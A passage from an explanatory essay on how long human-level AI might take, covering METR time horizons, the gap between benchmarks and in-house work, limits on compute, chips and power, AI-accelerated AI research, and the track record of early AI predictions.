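The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the fitted curve and held down the 80% horizon. But the calculation uses no tasks shorter than two hours, so the 80% horizons are extrapolations and are much less reliable than the 50% ones.

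At a 50% success rate, the best models can complete METR tasks that take people about 40 hours, roughly 18 times as long as the real work tasks OpenAI's agents can complete.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates a larger gap. He converted models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons at 80% success. These were 33 times as long as the horizons implied by OpenAI's in-house data and 41 times as long as those implied by Google's.

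Naam also estimates that the most capable AI of 1 September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 177 times Google's. This implies in-house horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. If he used the same figures throughout, the horizons he calculated for the companies' own models are between six and seven hours. The larger ratios therefore include both the gap between benchmarks and real work and the gap between these models and the best one, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairer comparison.

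His 12 minutes for OpenAI is close to the 16 minutes calculated above, so the in-house side of the comparison looks sound. The benchmark side is weaker because it comes from converting an index rather than testing the models on METR's tasks. Each step up the index multiplies the horizon, so a small error in the conversion can have a large effect. METR's own horizons are uncertain too. The factor of 2.3 ErnestScribbler found for systematic errors in human times would alone put the OpenAI gap anywhere from 14 to 76.

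Naam lists three objections that critics have raised:

- **Epoch AI's index may be the wrong measure.** This affects the size of the gap, for the reason just given, but OpenAI's figures would imply a large gap even without the index.
- **Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies.** Then OpenAI's and Google's data are a poor guide to the best AI in use. But the ratio of 33 compares OpenAI's models with themselves, so Anthropic's lead can't explain it.
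- **Some in-house tasks may be impossible.** A researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong, whereas METR removes broken tasks from its set.

The last objection matters most at 80% success. If 15% of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated were impossible for anyone, leaving them out would raise the October 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 34, which would halve Naam's gap. If 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent could only just reach 80% success. The objection could explain a good part of the gap, but impossible tasks would have to be very common to explain all of it.

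METR and OpenAI also measure time differently. METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code and would do the same work faster. A job that counts as four hours in METR's set might count as one hour at OpenAI, which makes OpenAI's agents look worse than they are.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. The calculation from OpenAI's March and October figures also gives a widening gap, but at 50% success it widened by only about half in seven months. Which success rate matters depends on the use. An employer can't replace an accountant with a system that fails half the time, so Naam has a good reason to prefer 80%, although the evidence at that level is much worse.

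### What a gap does to the date

A constant gap between benchmarks and real work delays human-level AI without preventing it. If AI can handle tasks 40 times as long on benchmarks as in real work, it reaches any given task length in real work 5.3 doublings later than on benchmarks, since 2^5.3 is about 40. That delay is 19 months at the current pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or about three years at the old pace of seven months.

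A growing gap is more serious. The horizon for real work then doubles more slowly than the benchmark horizon, according to

1/*R* = 1/*B* − 1/*G*,

where *R* is the doubling time for real work, *B* is the doubling time on the benchmark and *G* is the time the gap takes to double. Suppose that human-level AI requires a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) on real work, that the benchmark horizon is 40 hours today, and that the gap starts at 40-fold, which makes the real-work horizon one hour.

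| What happens to the gap | Doubling time for real work | Wait for a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| There is no gap | 3.6 months | 1.7 years |
| It stays at 40-fold | 3.6 months | 3.3 years |
| It doubles every 12 months | 5.1 months | 4.7 years |
| It doubles every 6 months | 9 months | 8.2 years |
| It doubles every 4 months | 3 years | 33 years |
| It doubles every 3.6 months | Infinite | Never |

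The wait would be 100 years only if the gap doubled about every 3.7 months, almost exactly as fast as the benchmark horizon. Real-work ability would then double only once in nine years. OpenAI's 50% horizon has been doubling every five months, which is close to the third row.

Its 80% horizon is the best evidence for a longer wait. At the rate calculated above, going from 16 minutes to a working year would take about 20 years. A small error in the figures for March or October could change that estimate to about ten years, or mean that the horizon never reaches a working year.

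All these waits are right only if steady doubling continues and doublings are a sensible unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. If OpenAI's real tasks are similar, a small gain in ability could lift OpenAI's 80% horizon from a quarter of an hour to half an hour or more, and the gap would partly close by itself. If difficulty rises more steeply with length on real tasks than on METR's, the gap will keep growing.

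### Evidence that abilities do spread

People have often forecast what AI will be good at from what it is already good at. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that this has worked poorly. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do a task only if a programmer could specify the steps. Neural networks then learned tasks that nobody knew how to specify. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do omits programming, mathematics and answering questions, which are among the most prominent abilities of today's models.

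For tasks that AI can't yet do at all, Erdil prefers to ask what the human brain needs to do them. He estimates that 10^15 operations a second are enough to run a brain, and 10^24 operations in total are enough to train one to age 30. Developers already have that much computing power, and for most tasks they also have as much data as a person sees. They lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one using at most 10^45 operations, while people had used somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30 on AI by early 2025.

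Erdil spreads the probability of finding the algorithm evenly over the powers of ten in between. A thousandfold increase in total computing by 2030 covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a chance of up to 20%. He halves this to 10% to allow for mistakes in the method, but notes that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

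The even spread is a guess, and a different guess would change the answer. But the argument doesn't depend on any benchmark, so a gap between benchmarks and real work doesn't weaken it. It also implies that abstract reasoning should be easier for AI than seeing and moving, which evolution has had far longer to perfect. Anyone who expects judgement to remain beyond AI for a century needs to explain why the brain would be so unusually efficient at it.

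Research mathematics is a harder test than a coding benchmark because nobody knows in advance which approach will work or how long it will take. In October 2026 OpenAI released results from an internal model, including an algorithm that multiplies whole numbers in very slightly fewer steps than most experts had thought possible. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, but it had published formal versions of many of the proofs.

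This success shows that AI can do more than short, routine work. It does less to answer the objection about training, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line but can't check a historian's interpretation or a plan for a hospital that way. Proving a conjecture also doesn't necessarily show that an AI can choose which questions are worth asking, as mathematicians do.

Evidence from companies is closer to ordinary work. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this estimate, which is a reason for caution, but generous ratings are unlikely to explain all of such a large rise.

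METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a better-controlled experiment. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The better model therefore made people more productive on this task. But the experiment was a pilot with a single task, and the goal, a shorter running time, was as easy to measure as any in METR's usual set.

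### Ability and adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Even if invention is fast, adoption can take decades. For example, factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years later, after they had rebuilt their factories around electric power.

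Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulators and managers have good reasons to go slowly. They also doubt that test results measure usefulness well, since a lawyer's job involves more than answering bar exam questions.

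The slow adoption they describe wouldn't directly delay any of the main targets. HLMI, full automation of labour and TED-AI all depend on what machines can do, whether or not anyone uses them. LEAP's definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale, but doesn't require anyone to buy it. Slow adoption matters much more for forecasts of unemployment or economic growth, and for Hanson's method of judging AI by its share of earnings. A forecaster who says "a century" and means that most offices will still employ people in 2126 may disagree very little with one who expects TED-AI in 2028.

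Slow adoption could also slow the growth of AI's abilities. Much of what a good nurse or sales manager knows is not written down, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI developers can learn it only by deploying systems and seeing where they fail. If so, AI can't match people in such jobs until employers have let developers test it there, which they will do most cautiously where failures are most serious. Self-driving cars developed this way, city by city, with years of supervised driving before companies removed the safety drivers.

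## What would make the wait last a century?

A century-long wait requires AI progress to slow down, unless the gap between benchmarks and real work keeps widening. Suppose human-level AI means handling tasks that take a person ten working years, or 20,000 hours. The best models manage tasks of about 40 hours, so that length has to grow 500-fold, which is nine doublings. Nine doublings would take 2.7 years at the current pace of 3.6 months each, or a little over five years at the old pace of seven months. They would take a century only if each one lasted 11 years, 37 times as long as now.

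Ten working years is only an example, because forecasters haven't agreed on what time horizon would count as human-level AI. The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AIs would have a 50% horizon of *years to decades* on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. AI may already be close to a ten-year horizon on such tasks, but it is not at human level in most other work.

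| Target | Doublings from 40 hours | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each | Doubling time that gives a 100-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 5.6 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 18 years |
| 10 working years | 9.0 | 2.7 years | 5.2 years | 11 years |
| 100 working years | 12.3 | 3.7 years | 7.2 years | 8 years |
| 100,000 working years | 22.3 | 6.7 years | 13 years | 4.5 years |

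The last row is the work of a thousand people for a century. Even for that much work, the doubling time would have to be 15 times as long as it is now for the wait to last a century. OpenAI's figures imply a 2.2-hour horizon for real research work, and starting from that horizon adds about four doublings to every row.

The slowdown would also have to come soon. If the current pace lasts until the end of 2027, only 5.4 of the nine doublings remain, and each would have to take 18 years. If it lasts until the end of 2028, two remain, at 48 years each.

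### A ceiling with no successor

Current methods might stop improving before AI reaches human level. METR's measurements rule out a ceiling on task length of a few hours but not one of a month or a year, so nobody knows how much longer these methods will work. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin lists abilities that today's models may mostly lack and today's training may not supply, including learning from a few examples, coping with unfamiliar situations and having original insights.

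Running a business exposes some of these weaknesses. An AI called Mona manages a café in Stockholm. It found an electricity supplier and dealt with Swedish officials, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that can't cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Wiblin points out that many new cafés fail under human managers too.

Experts have recently been wrong about what AI is missing, though. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought useful AI agents were a decade away, and others argued that agents would first need some major addition, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. Two months later, Karpathy had reversed his view after trying new coding agents. Wiblin found no progress on any of the supposed obstacles during those two months. As far as he can tell, more data and computing power had made each step reliable enough for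 agents to finish long tasks.

If current methods did reach a ceiling, progress would stop until somebody found better ones. If the chance of finding them were the same every year, the average wait would have to be 144 years to give even odds of a century without them. Recent breakthroughs have come much faster than that. Neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024.

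Three successes are a small, hand-picked sample, and the next step may be harder. But even if the average wait were 50 years, the chance of going a century without a successor would be only 14%. A low ceiling is therefore a good reason to expect a delay of decades, but a much weaker reason to expect one of a century.

### Money, chips and electricity

AI companies have been buying computing power at an exponential rate, which can't go on for long. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to METR's trend when they stop. Their reasoning has three steps:

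1. The time horizon depends on training computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much a developer gets out of each operation.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also takes computing power.
3. Computing power and the time horizon both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. Given the first two steps, the growth rate of the horizon must be proportional to the growth rate of computing power, so halving one halves the other.

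To test this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The developers of each family had used the same algorithms for all its models. The horizon rose with training computing power roughly as the theory requires, though it levelled off a little at the top of the range. They don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. This delayed the projected date for one-month tasks from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, and by seven years at 80%. Progress since then has exceeded even their faster scenario. A one-month task is two doublings from the present 40 hours, so at the current pace AI would complete one in mid-2027.

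#### How long the growth can last

The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Money is not yet limiting that growth. Annual revenue growth at the leading AI companies rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The industry is investing perhaps $600 billion this year, by Wiblin's estimate, and needs about that much yearly revenue to justify it. OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for over $200 billion between them by December. But if investment doubled every year, it would pass $9 trillion in 2030, about a twelfth of world output.

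Chips may run short sooner. AI companies have grown partly by taking chips and memory that would have gone into phones and games consoles, but by 2030 little will be left to take. The number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. The cost of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, although chips usually get cheaper as they age.

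Electricity sets a similar limit. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second and draws roughly a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) puts the computing power of all Nvidia's data-centre chips at 4 × 10^21 operations a second at the end of 2024. If that has doubled every seven months since, it is now around 4 × 10^22, which would take 40 gigawatts of H100s, or about 1% of the world's electricity. At that rate, the chips would need all of it in less than four years, after between six and seven more doublings. Newer chips need less energy per operation and countries can build power stations, but neither happens fast enough to keep up with a seven-month doubling time for long.

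#### What pace would remain

Computing power will probably keep growing after 2030, but more slowly. Over the past decade its price has fallen by around 30% a year, so a company with a fixed budget could double its computing power about every two years. The table shows how long the nine doublings would take if the horizon grew at the same rate as computing power, as it roughly did at OpenAI until 2025. In the last column, computing power first doubles six more times at today's rate.

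| What keeps growing | Doubling time | Wait if the slowdown starts now | Wait if it starts in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, at today's rate | 7 months | 5 years | 5 years |
| Spending stays flat, but chips get 30% cheaper every year | 1.9 years | 17 years | 9 years |
| Chips stop improving, but factories make 20% more every year | 3.8 years | 34 years | 15 years |
| Chips stop improving, and spending grows 3% a year with the world economy | 23 years | 210 years | 73 years |

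The wait would last a century if computing power grew by about 6% a year, starting now. For growth to be that slow, chips would have to nearly stop improving just as investors lost interest. This could happen, for example, if a financial crash came as chipmaking reached its physical limits, but a crash alone gives a figure closer to the second row.

Since 2024 the horizon has grown about twice as fast as computing power. That pace would halve the waits in the table if it continued, but it may not, because companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning so fast.

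#### Data

Good training data could also run out, and there is no growth rate to extrapolate for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who expect data to hold AI back and others who found that most algorithmic progress consists of getting more out of the same data. If human-written text ran out, models could still practise on problems that a computer can check, so they would keep improving at coding and mathematics. Progress would slow most on work such as management, because companies would have to collect examples of it at human speed.

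### Restrictions and disasters

Governments or companies could also stop the growth deliberately. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Mowshowitz notes that any such action would lengthen timelines.

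A pause adds its own length to the wait, so a century-long wait would require restrictions that last most of a century and cover every country able to train a large model. Cheaper chips would make these restrictions harder to enforce. If costs fell 30% a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $28 million in ten years and $800,000 in twenty. Universities and criminal gangs could afford that. The restrictions would also have to cover chipmaking and the publication of research.

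A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, might set the industry back five or ten years while other countries built chip factories. To delay AI by a century, a disaster would have to destroy much of modern industry and the knowledge needed to rebuild it.

A forecaster should leave some probability for both a lasting ban and a collapse. But these possibilities can produce a median of 100 years only for someone who thinks that one or the other is more likely than not, or who already had other strong reasons to expect a long wait. Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown or major disruption, such as the AI Futures Project's dates and the HLMI survey, exclude both.

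### Harder ideas

So far, companies have made their algorithms an estimated three to ten times as efficient every year, but they have also put far more into research. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the leading companies' staff has grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of chips even faster. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more researchers, because people find the easy improvements first.

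A standard equation for this, which Whitfill and colleagues also use, is

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*.

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, *E* is the effort that goes into research, *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. If effort grows exponentially, so does efficiency. If effort stays constant, progress continues but slows down, and after *t* years efficiency has grown by a factor of

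(1 + *βgt*)^(1/*β*),

where *g* is its growth rate when effort stopped rising.

This gives a rough estimate of the worst case, in which companies replace researchers and chips but never add more. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. If research effort has grown 3.3-fold a year, like the supply of chips, and doubling it doubles the speed of discovery (*λ* = 1), then *β* is about 0.95 and *g* is 1.25. Efficiency would then rise 15-fold in ten years and 150-fold in a hundred, so growth would be nearly linear.

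If each doubling of efficiency raises the time horizon as much as it did from 2019 to 2025, a 150-fold efficiency gain over a century would lift the horizon from 40 hours to about three months of work. At the faster rate of recent progress, the horizon would reach a little over two years. Both fall short of ten working years, so this scenario best supports a wait of a century or more. It requires growth in research effort to end almost immediately and AI to contribute nothing extra to the research as it improves.

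### AI that improves AI

AI already helps somewhat with AI research, which creates the feedback loop behind the shortest forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power, each additional point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and think it has been rising.

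At 9%, the loop has 60% of the strength it needs. It can't keep progress accelerating by itself, but it offsets more than half of the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Putting this into the frozen-effort calculation changes the answer enormously:

| How much the horizon gains from better algorithms | Wait for ten-year tasks, no help from AI | Wait with the loop at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2019 to 2025 | Over 100,000 years | About 275 years |
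| As in recent progress | About 450 years | About 24 years |

Small changes in the inputs move these numbers by decades or centuries, so they shouldn't be taken literally. They do show that anyone who expects the wait to last a century because ideas run out must also believe that AI will remain a poor research assistant.

Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why the loop might disappoint. The first is that AI may help with only part of the work. If training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one almost free, the total cost only halves, and progress then depends on the stage AI can't improve. The second, which Tadepalli also raises, is that the gains may be narrow. AI research could then accelerate for years while human-level AI remained distant.

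#### Anthropic

METR has the most direct evidence that the loop is working. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data, including results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the earlier rate of 1 gives the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project used.

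Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. The result also depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace.

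*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. The bottleneck finding matters most for a long forecast, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, along with most of the other key evidence. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also found that AI could not yet make very important contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

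#### Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and investment. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

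Both companies could be right. Anthropic may use AI more heavily in research, and an index can rise steadily while AI's help makes up for a slowdown in some other source of progress. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to forecast the loop using a model with only eight parameters. In February 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, the model predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

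This disagreement matters much more for two-year forecasts than for hundred-year ones. If the whole speed-up at Anthropic were an illusion, or ended tomorrow, progress would return to roughly the old pace, and nine doublings at seven months each would take about five years.

### The case for several decades

The best-known arguments for a long wait among people who work on AI imply a wait of a few decades. Wiblin says views within the industry on when superintelligence will arrive range from 2028 to 15, 20 or 25 years from now. Some economists outside the industry expect a longer wait. Erdil mentions William Nordhaus, who thinks the wait may be more than 100 years.

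In April 2025, Erdil's own median estimate was that AI would be able to do all remote work in about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less. Jobs that Americans can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, but other countries have fewer such jobs, so he estimated that remote work worldwide is worth $20 trillion. He then asked when AI revenue would reach that level, using the chipmaker Nvidia's sales as his measure.

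Extending Nvidia's revenue growth exponentially gave a wait of seven or eight years. But its revenue had grown in a straight line since early 2023, and extending that line gave centuries. Erdil thought the straight line much too pessimistic and chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling. His precedent was internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, and has since doubled at most twice more, after inflation.

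Nvidia's revenue has grown faster than the straight line, which would have put it at about $300 billion a year by autumn 2026. Revenue in the latest quarter was $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua, which is double the figure of a year earlier and equivalent to about $460 billion a year. Reaching $20 trillion from there would take 5.4 more doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take until 2032. If growth slows by 30% with each doubling, as Erdil expected, it would take roughly 14 to 20 years, depending on whether the slowdown begins with the next doubling or the one after.

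His second argument is that AI will need many more chips to do the work. Computers have a smaller cost advantage over people on recently automated tasks than on those automated earlier. They are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but less than ten times faster at online research. He therefore expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces. His natural threshold is the computing power of all the world's brains, at 10^15 operations a second each. The present stock of chips would have to double between seven and eight times to reach it. That would take a little over four years at today's rate, about 15 if companies stop increasing their budgets, and nearly 30 if chips stop improving and factories make 20% more of them every year.

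Erdil also doubts that AI research can advance much faster than everything else. Researchers do much more than code, experiments need computers, and many improvements in algorithms work only at a large scale. He gave about a 10% chance that progress in algorithms would speed up tenfold within a decade while the stock of chips no more than doubled. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training computing power is some evidence against him, but the speedup was far less than tenfold, and the company's computing power was still growing quickly.

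Erdil still doesn't predict a century-long wait, because he also expects a feedback loop, though a broader and later one. He thinks that once AI has automated much of the economy, it will produce more of everything AI development needs, including chips, power stations and data, and progress will speed up again.

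## What became of early predictions of human-level AI?

Some early AI researchers were badly wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive, and people who expect a long wait often cite their predictions. But other researchers of the time expected it to take much longer, and critics who said computers would never manage particular tasks were often wrong too.

### The optimists

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) suggested that ten people spend two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" over the summer. This was ambitious but more modest than the proposal's reputation, since they didn't promise a machine as intelligent as a person. McCarthy recalled in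 2006 that the workshop, where the field got its name, had fallen short of his expectations because AI was harder than they had thought.

Bolder predictions soon followed. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, traced many famous ones to their original sources. Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction.

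In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date this line to 1965, when it reappeared in a book. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But even if machines were better at everything, people would still have a comparative advantage in the jobs where the machines' lead was smallest. Simon's claim was about what machines would be able to do, and by 1980 it was plainly false.

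Marvin Minsky, another Dartmouth organiser, was vaguer about dates. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime"; he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". He doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could match people in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. A smartphone from 2015 is 2.9 million times as fast as that computer.

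The most extreme prediction attributed to Minsky may not be his. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article misnamed Alan Turing as "Ronald", and one of the researchers the journalist visited said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context.

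The mathematician I. J. Good gave more exact dates and kept changing them. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 date.

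Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts suggested that human-level AI might come within a few decades. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. The main collection of published forecasts contains only three made between 1971 and 1992. It is therefore a myth that researchers have been promising human-level AI in twenty years ever since Dartmouth.

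### What researchers expected in 1972

Long estimates were already common half a century ago. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when a computer would show intelligence "at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years.

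The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. That year passed without human-level AI, so 59% of respondents were too optimistic. The correct answer was the longest option, and more people chose it than either of the others.

The poll was crude. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that it seems to have offered only five answers, so someone who expected a 35-year wait might have had to choose 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were. Michie wrote that forecasters had no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress and could only collect opinions.

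No comparable survey is known from the next three decades. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists those that followed, including these:

| Year | Who answered | Median date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | 2022 | 50 years |
| 2005 | 26 people at technology conferences | 2085 | 80 years |
| 2006 | People at a conference for Dartmouth's 50th anniversary | After 2056 | Over 50 years |
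| 2009 | 21 people at a conference on AGI | 2040 | 31 years |
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference on AGI's impact | 2050 | 39 years |

The two shortest waits come from conferences about AGI, which people who think AGI is hopeless tend not to attend. MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, warns that enthusiasts were overrepresented even in the 2005 survey. Typical researchers may therefore have expected a longer wait than the table suggests. Hanson's 2012 estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away was longer than these medians, but not wildly so.

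### The pessimists

Critics of AI usually predicted what computers could never do, rather than dates. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers could not translate well. The words of one language don't match those of another one to one, so a translator needs intuition, which Taube thought no computer could have. Computers can now translate well. He also seems to have argued that machines could not learn, although he admitted that some programs had already learned to play games.

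In the same year, the philosopher John Lucas tried to prove that AI was impossible. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains a true statement it can't prove. Lucas argued that people can see the truth of such a statement, so a machine can never match a mind. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, point out that nobody has written down the equivalent statement for a human being, so we don't know that people would do any better. The argument also assumes that a program is consistent, but a real one may be as inconsistent as a person.

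The best-known critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote the report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He mocked the chess programs of the time, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old beginner. He argued that good players notice the promising part of the board without checking every alternative, and that programs could not do this. Two years later the program Mac Hack beat him. He replied that he had been describing existing programs, not predicting what later ones would do.

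That defence is fair, though Dreyfus invited the misunderstanding. According to Muehlhauser, Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's criticisms of those methods largely correct. But chess did not require a machine to think as people do. Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second.

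Dreyfus never put a date on his doubts about chess, but the astrophysicist Piet Hut did for Go. Shortly after Deep Blue's victory, he told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years, or even longer, before a computer beat people at Go. This seemed reasonable because Go has far too many possible moves for Deep Blue's approach. AlphaGo, which learned to judge positions instead of only searching through them, beat one of the world's best players 19 years later, so Hut's estimate was too long by a factor of at least five.

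Driving is a similar case. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task too complicated to reduce to rules. Google announced in 2010 that its self-driving cars had driven 140,000 miles, with people on board to take over if necessary.

Michie thought that machine translation would need a vast store of knowledge. He used an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which councillors refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. A translator has to know something about politics to tell who "they" are in each case. Michie was right that the knowledge is necessary, but language models can now resolve such sentences by learning it from ordinary text, without anybody typing it in.

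These pessimists were mostly right that the methods they knew would not be enough, but they failed to allow for the invention of new ones. The optimists wrongly expected the methods they knew to keep working on harder problems.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth organisers, avoided both mistakes. In 1963 he expected no spectacular results from simulated neural networks for ten or twenty years, unless somebody made a breakthrough in understanding the brain. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off but didn't call them impossible. He also warned that most prophecies are too conservative because people tend to extrapolate in a straight line, while technology tends to grow exponentially. Muehlhauser suspects he would have agreed with Shannon if he had studied the field for more than forty hours in the 1960s, though he admits this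 is hard to judge in hindsight.

### Counting the predictions

Famous quotations are a poor sample, because people repeat the most embarrassing ones. Armstrong and Sotala tried to be more systematic by using a database of 257 predictions about AI, made between 1950 and 2012, that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Ninety-five of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

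Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a prediction was a range, he took the midpoint. If it gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year, and for a group of experts he took the median. He used dates for AI somewhat below or far above human level without adjusting them. He had to interpret phrases such as "during this century".

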